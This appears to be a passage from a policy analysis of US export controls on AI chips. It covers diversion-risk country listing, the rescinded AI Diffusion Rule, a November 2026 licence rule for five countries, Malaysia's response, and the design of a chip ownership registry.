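A gap of this size would justify an inquiry, but not yet an accusation. As with Megaspeed, the chips could still be in boxes, or a distributor could have lawfully sold them to a buyer in a neighbouring country. Comparing several years helps because stored chips, unlike diverted ones, will eventually be installed and add to the country's demand for power. The figures are rough because customs codes generally group AI servers with other computers.

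The comparison is also least reliable in the countries that matter most. If a country has 1,000 megawatts of capacity, 50,000 missing chips account for only 70 megawatts, or 7%, which can easily fall within the estimate's margin of error. W.Media's *Malaysia, Thailand targeted for AI chip curbs over China concerns* describes a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia while Oracle and others were investing heavily in data centres there. Legitimate growth would be expected to raise imports, but higher imports also make smuggling easier to hide.

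Documented cases of diversion and unexplained imports are the best grounds for listing a country, because they concern chips specifically. A country's re-export laws and cooperation are more useful as conditions for leaving the list. BIS could drop transshipment volume and company formation as criteria with little loss.

### What a listing would require

If a cloud company in a listed country orders 2,000 H200s, what happens next depends on the consequence BIS attaches to being listed.

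Under a notification requirement, the seller tells BIS about an order and ships it without waiting for approval. CNAS argues that BIS could introduce this requirement under its existing powers. Notification would not block any shipments by itself, but an official could see, for example, that five new companies at the same address had bought 10,000 chips between them.

When a licence carries a presumption of approval, the seller has to wait for a decision but has good reason to expect approval. BIS can attach conditions to the licence. For large orders, the 2023 CNAS paper suggested a visit to the buyer's site, sign-off by sales staff in the United States, and a contract requiring the buyer to get a licence before reselling. One approval could cover all later sales to a buyer that BIS had vetted, which would limit the paperwork.

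Case-by-case review lets BIS refuse an order if the data centre doesn't exist or nobody can explain where the money came from. This is a real barrier to front companies, but the review takes skilled staff, and honest buyers can't be sure of getting their chips in time. An agency with too few analysts would probably either approve orders it had barely read or hold them for months.

A quantity cap, by contrast, limits a country's total imports. Once other buyers have used up the allowance, BIS refuses the 2,000 chips even if the customer is a university with a clean record. But the cap limits smuggling without anyone having to identify the smugglers, because a country that can import only 50,000 chips cannot divert 60,000. BIS can also combine these consequences, as it did in January 2025.

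### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export controlled AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trade that BIS considered low-risk. It also introduced controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

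Lawyers soon described the result as three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* shows which countries are in each tier. The table converts the rule's TPP limits into numbers of H200 chips, at 15,800 TPP per chip.

| | First tier | Middle tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | All other countries | Macau and group D:5, including China and Russia |
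| Ordinary orders | No licence for companies with headquarters in the tier, if they certify how they will use the chips | Presumption of approval up to the country's cap, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Country cap for 2025–2027 | None | 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H200s | – |
| Small orders | Covered by the tier's exception | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer a year, or 1,700 H200s | No such exception |

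The exception for small orders included some safeguards against diversion. The seller had to deal directly with the final owner, not through a distributor, and had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H200s. But the limit applied to each buyer separately, and small orders did not count towards the national cap. Thirty front companies, each certifying that it was within its limit, could have bought 51,000 H200s in a year, slightly more than the cap allowed the whole country in three years. BIS would have been notified of the larger shipments but would have had to spot the pattern itself.

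If a middle-tier country's government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting chips, BIS could double the country's cap to the equivalent of 100,000 H200s. The February 2025 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) listed no countries that had given such assurances.

Large data-centre companies could also get around the caps by applying to become validated end users, which required an intensive review and a commitment to security conditions. Companies from the first tier could obtain a single authorisation to build anywhere outside the third tier. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from the middle tier could obtain a separate authorisation for each country, with an allowance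 that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. The 2027 allowance equals about 320,000 H200s for one company, more than six times the cap for the rest of the country.

### What the tiers measured

BIS intended the rule to reduce diversion. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let it see where chips were and who had them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also describes the rule as a response to rerouting through third countries. A worldwide requirement also avoids a weakness of short lists, which smugglers can get around by moving to a country that isn't listed.

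BIS's sorting of countries had less to do with diversion. A first-tier country needed measures against diversion, but it also needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. A country with excellent export controls could fail that second test, and BIS did not explain in the rule how it had assessed individual countries. Poland belongs to all four international control regimes and is in A:5, yet BIS placed it in the middle tier with Malaysia. BIS put Taiwan in the first tier, although it belongs to none of the regimes and is in D:3. Taiwan's importance to chip production explains its place better than an unusually low risk of diversion does.

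The caps are stronger evidence, because Iceland and Malaysia had the same allowance, although few people would say they carry the same risk. BIS based the allowances for middle-tier companies with validated status on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest AI models, and set them about 12 months behind the frontier. This controls where the most powerful models may be trained, which would be a reason for caps even without any smuggling.

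The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated this wider aim openly, calling it essential not to "offshore" AI and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". The rule therefore sorted countries only partly by diversion risk and mostly by how much frontier computing power the United States would accept within their borders. It limited smuggling largely by limiting total imports.

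### The objections and the end of the rule

The new tiers were added alongside the old country groups. Exporters had to use the tiers for the main class of controlled chips, but they still had to check groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 for somewhat weaker chips under entry 3A090.b. Poland was a trusted partner under the old groups but subject to a cap under the tiers. The old groups had never measured diversion, so any serious attempt to do so would need a new list. That is a good reason to add a diversion-risk group, but a weaker defence of these tiers, which did not measure diversion consistently either.

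The treatment of allies was harder to defend. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. The practical burden was lighter than it looked, because buyers in these countries could use the exception for small orders, larger companies could seek validated status, and governments could negotiate a higher cap. But German companies did not have to do any of this, and BIS had not explained why it put Portugal in a riskier group than Spain.

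A third complaint was that caps would push customers towards other suppliers. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that country-wide restrictions work only if they cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, and that restrictions this broad weaken American companies now and risk moving supply chains away from US technology later. In 2025 the immediate danger was small. Chinese buyers were paying smugglers for Nvidia chips because domestic ones were slower, so a Polish or Indian cloud company had little reason to choose the Chinese chips. The long-term worry is more convincing, because the rule set no allowances beyond 2027 and a government planning a ten-year data-centre programme would have to consider what BIS might do after that.

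The Trump administration sided with the critics. On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The official reasons, as summarised by the law firm Crowell & Moring, were that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. They did not include a finding that the rule would have failed to reduce smuggling. BIS never enforced the rule before formally rescinding it in November 2026, so there is no record of how the caps would have worked, and the smuggling in 2025 is not evidence against them.

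Officials soon began work on a narrower list. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on Thailand and Malaysia because chips might be rerouted through them to China (The Nation, *US plans to restrict AI chip exports to Thailand and Malaysia*, 2025). Ten days after the report, Malaysia announced its permit requirement. The timing suggests that the prospect of being listed can change a government's behaviour before any rule exists, although Malaysia may already have been preparing the measure.

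Some analysts would rather use that leverage to work with Malaysia than to restrict it. In an article for Pacific Forum, contributors to a report by DSET, a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, recommend that the United States target the China-linked supply chain inside Malaysia and help the Malaysian government shape the rules for AI infrastructure. That would avoid restricting honest Malaysian buyers, but investigators would need to know which companies belong to the chain. A country-wide licence requirement can be applied without that knowledge, which is much of its appeal to an agency that often learns the names of front companies after the servers have gone.

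## The five-country licence rule of November 2026

BIS chose the country-wide approach. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who sends a controlled AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has needed a licence, unless the chip is going to an American company. The requirement is part of a 132-page interim final rule. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this type of rule takes effect at once and lets an agency skip most of the normal process, including advance notice and comment. The agency collects comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

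### Where the countries are listed

BIS added the five countries to section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) of the EAR, which sets the licence requirement for advanced chips by destination, rather than creating a new lettered country group. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the older requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Exporters therefore have to check three groups based on other dangers, plus the five countries, which BIS chose for their diversion risk and which in effect form a diversion-risk country group.

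BIS named the five countries in a single licence provision instead of putting them in a lettered country group. Any provision of the EAR can refer to a lettered group, so BIS could have used one to withhold licence exceptions or to control other goods, such as chipmaking tools. Because the list applies only to the one provision, Malaysia keeps its old status for almost everything else it buys from the United States, which limits the burden on honest trade. To use the list for another purpose, BIS will have to write it into another provision.

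The listing also affects the manufacture and packaging of advanced logic chips. Factories must presume that a customer's design is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get a Taiwanese factory to make its product, even if the product has nothing to do with AI.

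### Who needs a licence

Whoever moves the chip must obtain the licence. A Taiwanese server maker that ships to Johor must apply to BIS, and so must a Malaysian distributor that sells a server from its warehouse to a nearby company. A company that keeps running the servers it already had on 19 November doesn't have to apply. The country requirement therefore lets BIS check new sales and resales, but gives it no information about chips that arrived earlier and have since disappeared. The requirement is also based on a chip's destination, so it does not apply if a Malaysian company sends its servers to the Philippines, which is not on the list.

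In its outline of the rule, BIS promises case-by-case review for data centres that want to serve Chinese companies, but it gives no review standard for the five-country licence. For a Malaysian company trying to finance a data centre, the standard matters nearly as much as the requirement, because a bank can lend against a presumption of approval but will be more cautious if an official may refuse the chips after the building is finished.

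No country licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter, re-exporter or transferor must still report the transaction.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Neither has to agree, so the list could grow quickly if smugglers moved elsewhere. BIS's summary describes how countries are added but gives no criteria for removing them, so a government that tightens its own export laws cannot be sure its country will be taken off the list.

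BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it does not limit this warning to the five. Such countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the American export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for American goods. Import restrictions are probably the most serious threat, because they could hurt manufacturers with no connection to chips. The summary does not define toleration, so BIS might mistake a government that lacks the staff to inspect its data centres for one that chooses not to inspect them.

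### The same order from two buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives two orders for delivery to Johor, each for 100 servers with eight H200s apiece. One comes from a Malaysian-owned data-centre operator and the other from the local subsidiary of an American cloud company. Each order contains 800 chips, or about 12.6 million TPP.

| | Malaysian operator | American subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
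| Delivery of the servers | Server maker needs a licence | Server maker needs no licence but must report the sale |
| BIS's role | Can refuse the sale | Receives a report |
| Later sale of 50 servers to another Malaysian company | Operator needs a licence | Subsidiary needs a licence, because the new owner is not American |
| Renting all 800 chips to a company from Beijing | Licence needed | Licence needed |

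The rule treats the two buyers differently only at the first step, but that step decides who can open a data centre on time. The American subsidiary can promise its customers a date as soon as Nvidia has chips to sell, while the Malaysian operator must also wait for BIS.

If the rule had been in force earlier, a licensing officer would probably have reviewed the orders in the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases. The officer might still have approved Megaspeed's, because the company had real data centres with tens of thousands of chips. A licence review is much more likely to expose a buyer with no data centre than one that intends to install most of its chips and sell the rest.

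### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

The other half of the rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. That is about 760 H200s (95 eight-chip servers) or about 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. The requirement also applies if a centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving the chips. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Centres that already provided this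 much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". (Johnson applies the 90 days to pending chip sales, but for hardware the rule offers only a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.) Regulating rented computing power is a large change for BIS, which had reaffirmed in 2014 that cloud computing was outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

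### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it "in the future", according to *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. It did both eighteen months later. Until then, the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied.

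The November rule removes the worldwide licence requirement, several of its licence exceptions and the control on AI model weights. It keeps an exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing items, and it still applies the direct-product provision for advanced chips worldwide. Data centre operators in Poland or India no longer face the risk that a future administration will start enforcing their country's cap.

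The new country requirement replaces one that covered almost the whole world. It applies to only five countries and relies on individual licences instead of national caps. Unlike caps, licences limit smuggling only if officials can recognise a bad application, or if smugglers are too afraid of scrutiny to apply.

### Why these five countries

BIS offers little evidence for its choice of countries. In its summary, it describes the five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In the outline that follows, it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a higher bar. Neither passage cites a case, a trade figure or a criterion for any of the five. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention them.

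Public evidence supports three of the choices. Prosecutors describe smuggling schemes that used Malaysia and Thailand, and the Megaspeed investigation and the 2025 fraud case involve Singapore. The case against Indonesia is weaker, although it was one of the nine countries that CNAS singled out in 2023, which did not include Brazil. BIS may have intelligence about Indonesia and Brazil that it cannot publish, but it could easily have said so.

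The omissions are also hard to explain. BIS named four of CNAS's nine countries, and exports to Vietnam already needed a licence because it is in group D:1. That leaves India, the Philippines, Taiwan and the UAE. The Keelung indictments are better public evidence of diversion through Taiwan than anything BIS has cited about Brazil. A practical reason to leave Taiwan out is that a licence requirement could slow the companies there that build Nvidia's servers. That reason doesn't apply to the UAE, whose classification BIS loosened only four months before it issued the rule.

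Defenders of a short list can answer that BIS has to start somewhere and can add countries as it finds new routes. This is a good answer to the charge that the list is incomplete, but it is less helpful to Brazil, which has to bear the consequences of being listed without knowing what it would have to change to be removed.

Politics and haste may account for some of the gaps. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling. The department issued the rule as President Trump set off for Asia, and it took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BIS must now explain and administer the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote it.

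### The exemption for American companies

A sound enforcement argument supports the exemption. A large American cloud company has executives, bank accounts and records within reach of American courts, and it would risk its whole business by diverting a few thousand chips, whereas a front company in Kuala Lumpur risks very little. Exempting orders from review also gives BIS staff more time for the suspicious ones.

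But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, and front companies can be American too, as Janford Realtor and Hao Global were. A similar company could set up a Malaysian subsidiary and order servers for it. Unless BIS applies further tests to the buyer, the seller would have to file a report but would not need a licence. The report might help investigators later, but it would not stop the shipment.

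The treatment of allied companies is even harder to justify on enforcement grounds. Under the Diffusion Rule, German and Japanese cloud companies could apply for the same authorisation as American ones and faced the same review. Under the November rule, a German company needs a licence for its data centre in Malaysia, while an American competitor there needs neither a licence nor a review. American courts have less power over the German company than over the American one, but German courts have ample power over it.

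The exemption therefore makes good sense for a handful of very large companies, but it gives every other American company an advantage that enforcement doesn't explain. BIS could fix much of this by requiring American buyers to pass a one-time review and letting companies from close allies apply on the same terms. American cloud companies would then lose some of their head start. According to the press release, the United States wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology", and an exemption that helps American companies sell computing power in Southeast Asia fits that aim well.

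### The response in Malaysia

Malaysia has much to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 at 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion.

On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. The smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls were enough to cause this, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole slowdown to the licence requirement. Mustaffa finds that projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies are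 most at risk. The limit on renting out computing power may matter more to these projects than the country licence does, because a licence to buy chips is of little use to an operator that has lost its main customers.

The government's first response was cooperative. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply and asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word from the United States.

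Within a week, Malaysia was also preparing to warn data centre operators about companies on American blacklists, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Tan cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was less clear. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States, but would reject similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). BIS's licence requirement contains no such condition, because it covers chips entering Malaysia, whoever made them, rather than exports from Malaysian factories. Anwar said he had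 raised the matter with Trump at a summit in Manila, so he may have been describing a wider trade negotiation. His remarks do not show whether Malaysia has accepted the licence requirement or will resist it.

### Congress and the licensing workload

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on the day of its release. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced AI chips were not for sale to its foremost enemy. That is true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not of the H200, which the Chinese company ByteDance has already received under licence. A Malaysian university now needs a licence for the H200 too.

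The rule will also create a lot of work. If half of Malaysia's 117 approved projects belong to non-American companies, and each orders controlled chips four times a year, BIS will receive about 230 applications a year from Malaysian projects alone. For each one, someone must check who owns the buyer, whether the site exists and whether it has enough power for the chips. Applications from data centres with Chinese customers will arrive at the same time, because of the February deadline. Blanket approvals for trusted buyers would reduce the load.

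If delays were long, honest operators would lose customers and BIS would come under pressure to approve applications with little scrutiny. In early December the rule was only weeks old, so little could be learned yet from processing times. Morrison Foerster expects Congress to watch closely, and it advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Companies in the five countries have at least as much reason to ask BIS how it will judge their applications and what would get their country off the list.

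## What a chip registry would record, and who would report to it

A chip registry would record each controlled chip's identity, owner and location, and the companies that sell or hold the chip would have to update the record when any of these changes. It would help a licensing officer who approves 800 chips for a data centre in Johor find out a year later whether they are still there, which is not easy now. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to tell who possessed a chip after export.

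A chip registry would work much like car registration. The authorities record each car's number and keeper, and the keeper reports a sale. The record is not a permit to buy a car, and it won't help the police find a stolen car that has been driven abroad. A licence, by contrast, is permission that BIS gives before a transaction. A company's sales records cover only its own customers, so they usually end before the smuggling starts. A registry would rely entirely on what people report, whereas a tracking device produces its own evidence of where a chip is.

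### The main designs

In an October 2023 paper for CNAS, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry from which BIS could choose chips to inspect. The paper built on Grunewald's research for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. BIS would collect the first entries through export licences with a presumption of approval. Owners would then have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip.

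Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners in the same year, but wanted it to help governments verify limits on the training of large AI models. They couldn't verify those limits if someone could secretly stockpile unrecorded chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Shavit's work as a precedent for a registry under an international agreement, and estimates that a regulator could set one up in less than a year. Such a registry would have to include chips in the United States and China, whereas a registry for export control can leave out chips that stay in the United States under American ownership.

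In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed a smaller scheme, the notification requirement, and included draft regulatory text in an appendix to their CNAS paper.

| | CNAS registry (2023) | Registry under an international agreement | CNAS notification requirement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Exporter, then each owner | Chip owners and data-centre operators | The owner before the transfer |
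| What they report | Chip and owner; resale, destruction or loss | Chips owned and their location | Serial number, product, new owner, operator of the new site, dates |
| When | At export and after each such event | At registration and at each sale | By the end of the month after the transfer |
| Who receives it | BIS | A central regulator | BIS |

Some designs would require more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start each record at the factory, add the owner's declared use, and have certified outside auditors visit large data centres. Others would register sites or clusters instead of chips. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to list large groups of advanced chips inside the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify* also considers registering every data centre that draws more than one megawatt, enough to power about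 1,000 H100s. Lists of sites or clusters would help a government find out who could train a large model, but they would do little about a front company that keeps 50 servers in a warehouse for three weeks before shipping them to China.

### The notification requirement in detail

BIS could add the draft text to the part of the EAR that covers special reports. Grunewald and Fist modelled it on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. The draft rule would apply when more than 100 items under entry 4A090 change owner or location within three months, if a foreign place or company is involved.

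If a Singaporean distributor sells 150 servers to a Malaysian company on 3 March, it must email BIS a spreadsheet by 30 April with a row for each server. Each row gives the server's serial number, product name and export classification, the dates of the transfer, and the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever runs the new site. The distributor must also attach the purchase order if there is one. If the Malaysian company later sells the servers to a firm in Jakarta, the Malaysian company, not the distributor, must report that sale.

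The threshold is too high. Entry 4A090 covers computers, so an eight-chip server presumably counts as one item, and a company could move 100 servers, or 800 chips, every three months without telling BIS. The typical smuggling vendor in the CNAS model sells about half of the 3,200 chips a year this would allow. Janford Realtor's 400 A100s would have counted as 50 items if they were in eight-chip servers. BIS could fix this by counting chips or TPP instead of items and by combining the purchases of related companies.

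The deadline is also loose enough that a company that receives servers on 3 March could have them in Shenzhen before BIS learns of the sale. Leases and loans don't count as a change of ownership, so a front company could remain the registered owner of servers that another firm controls, although moving them would still be reportable. On the other hand, the definition of a location change is wider than necessary because it includes moves between two buildings of the same company. A Malaysian operator that shifts 101 servers across its own campus would have to file.

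### What identifies a chip

The draft specifies "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device". For most hardware that means a serial number, which the manufacturer prints on a label and usually also stores in the electronics. Anyone can copy a label, so a dummy server like those alleged in the Supermicro case could match the registry entry for the real one. The stored number is better, but an inspector normally reads it through software, and whoever controls the machine can change what the software displays.

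A cryptographic key is much harder to fake. During production, the manufacturer places a secret number inside the chip and records a matching public number. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random message. The chip uses its secret number to compute a signature for that message, which the inspector verifies with the public number without learning the secret one. Each check uses a new message, so a signature recorded from an earlier check won't pass.

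Some of the hardware for this already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip, that could support verified statements about its location. CNAS's 2024 paper reports that some firms use similar features to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised a chip, but warns that commercial designs are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Such an attacker might extract the chip's key and make a cheap device that imitates the chip. If each chip has its own key, the attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip, which would probably be too expensive for most smugglers unless a design flaw exposed many keys at once.

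Even a perfect key shows only that a particular chip exists and has power, not who owns it or where it is. An operator in Johor could forward the inspector's message to a chip in Shenzhen and send back the answer. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses remote checks meant to establish a chip's location. Chips in storage cannot respond, so their registry entries would still depend on labels and the owner's honesty.

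### One chip from factory to scrap

The record of an H200 would ideally begin when the factory in Taiwan finishes it. Nvidia, as the designer, would enter the chip's serial number and public key. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding a physical identifier at this point, and argues that it would be hard to build a secret factory to make untraced "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so the registry would have few factories to cover. An honest error would probably be a miscount of chips that fail testing, but a dishonest employee could also write off working chips as failures and sell them. Customers can deceive the factory too. CNAS (2025) cites reports that TSMC, the largest Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made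 two to three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors, and notes that TSMC was under investigation over them.

The server maker mounts eight chips in a server and records which chips are in it. A worker may scan a chip's serial number twice or assign it to the wrong server. More seriously, someone may sell chips separately and record them as installed. CNAS found Chinese sellers advertising servers that contained banned Nvidia chips but were built by Chinese manufacturers, which suggests that smugglers also bring in separate modules for assembly in China. A registry that listed only complete servers would miss these modules. The CNAS draft has this weakness because it requires a serial number for each item transferred, and the item is usually the server.

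At the first sale, the seller enters the buyer's name and address. The seller can easily make mistakes over trading names and subsidiaries. Deliberately false entries usually name a front company, and the seller may not know that it is one. The entry still has some value because BIS can search it, and a property company that acquires several hundred AI chips should attract attention.

The buyer would install the server and report its location to the registry. In a smuggling case that *The Information* investigated, a broker helped a Chinese company set up a Malaysian firm, gave the firm a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre for 2,400 H100s to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect them. The chips later left for China. A registry could have listed the correct owner and building for several weeks, but the building would have been wrong once the chips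 were shipped.

Resale is the most important step and the easiest to hide, because the seller only has to skip the report. The registry entry then looks the same as if the seller had kept the chip. But if the serial number later turns up in China, perhaps in a photograph or a warranty claim, investigators can use the registry to find the last company that reported owning the chip. That company must explain what happened to the chip, and BIS can check what else the company has bought.

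Repairs make the record less reliable over time. CNAS (2023) estimated that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year, so an operator with 10,000 chips would replace around 500. A technician who swaps a chip and forgets to update the registry leaves two errors, one for the chip removed and one for its replacement. A dishonest operator could also use failures to hide smuggling, by reporting 800, scrapping the 500 chips that failed and sending the other 300 to China. BIS would struggle to show that 800 was implausible, because estimates of annual failure rates range from less than 1%, implied by Nvidia's specification for the A100, to about 28%, implied by a study of an older supercomputer.

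When an owner scraps a chip, someone should close its entry. The 2023 proposal requires a report of destruction, but the 2025 draft covers only changes of owner or location. Even an honest owner may throw away a dead chip without reporting it, which leaves its entry open permanently. False reports are another problem, because nobody will look for a working chip that its owner has declared destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and prevent repairs. A cheaper option for export control would be to require owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer, which could read the identifier and close the entry.

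### Matching the records

If both sides of a sale have to report, BIS can compare their accounts. Suppose a distributor reports selling 1,000 servers in a quarter, and its buyers report receiving 940. The 60 missing servers contain 480 chips, worth $24 million at the $50,000 a chip that smugglers charged in one 2024 order.

Most of the gap may have an innocent explanation. BIS might find that 30 of the servers were still in transit when the quarter ended, that a slow buyer had not yet reported 12, and that 3 had gone back to the manufacturer as faulty. For the remaining 15, BIS can look up the serial numbers and the buyers the distributor named in the registry. If the distributor named a company founded three months earlier as the buyer of all 15, BIS has a good lead. But BIS still can't tell from the records whether the buyer received the servers and didn't report them, the distributor invented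 the sale to hide its own diversion, or someone stole them on the way.

BIS can check the distributor's stock with a simple balance:

opening stock + purchases − sales − losses = expected stock

If the distributor began the quarter with 80 servers, bought 1,040, sold 1,000 and lost none, it should have 120 left. If it reports 70, then 50 are unaccounted for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip registry with nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors use much the same balance for uranium and plutonium. A persistent shortage of servers is easier to interpret than one of plutonium, because a plant can't avoid losing some plutonium in its pipes, whereas servers are whole objects with serial numbers.

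The 940 servers that do match are a bigger problem, because a match means only that the seller and the buyer gave the same account. If a front company bought 100 of them, reported the purchase promptly and shipped them to China the following week, the records would still match. Two companies working together can also keep their accounts consistent as long as nobody visits to check.

Under the 2025 notification requirement, BIS would not get the figure of 940, because only the previous owner reports. BIS would have the distributor's account but nothing from the buyers until they resold the servers. It could still catch a distributor that sold servers secretly by comparing what server makers shipped to the distributor with what the distributor reported selling. Requiring each buyer to confirm delivery would be an easy improvement, and a front company that later claimed never to have had the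 goods would then have a false statement on record.

Sales records can also be used to check whether owners have declared all their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of these records from chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and distributors. The method works best near the top of the supply chain, where a few companies handle most of the chips and already need good records for billing and warranties.

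In the Megaspeed case, BIS could have used a registry to look up how many chips the company had imported, instead of having to ask Nvidia for records. Someone would still have had to count the chips to discover that some were missing.

### Scale, cost and older chips

A chip registry would be a small database, even though manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald put the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million and planned for growth to 10 million. At a kilobyte each, 10 million entries would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. There are far fewer owners than chips, because most of the chips are in large data centres. If the average owner held 1,000 chips, 10 million chips would have 10,000 owners.

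Checking the entries takes more work than storing them. Suppose exporters report 200,000 servers a year and 6% fail to match at first, as in the example above. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to clear up each of the 12,000 mismatches, the work takes 4,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time staff. Investigating the few hundred cases still unresolved would require people with much more skill, some of them in Asia. According to CNAS (2025), BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia combined.

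The registry itself should be affordable. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a pilot, including inspections by existing staff, would cost less than $1 million, mostly for setting up the database. Their full programme would cost $10–12 million a year, nearly all of it for inspections. They also expected the cost to industry to be small, because large sellers already track their chips and could automate the reports. This is plausible for Dell, but a small reseller would have to type in serial numbers by hand.

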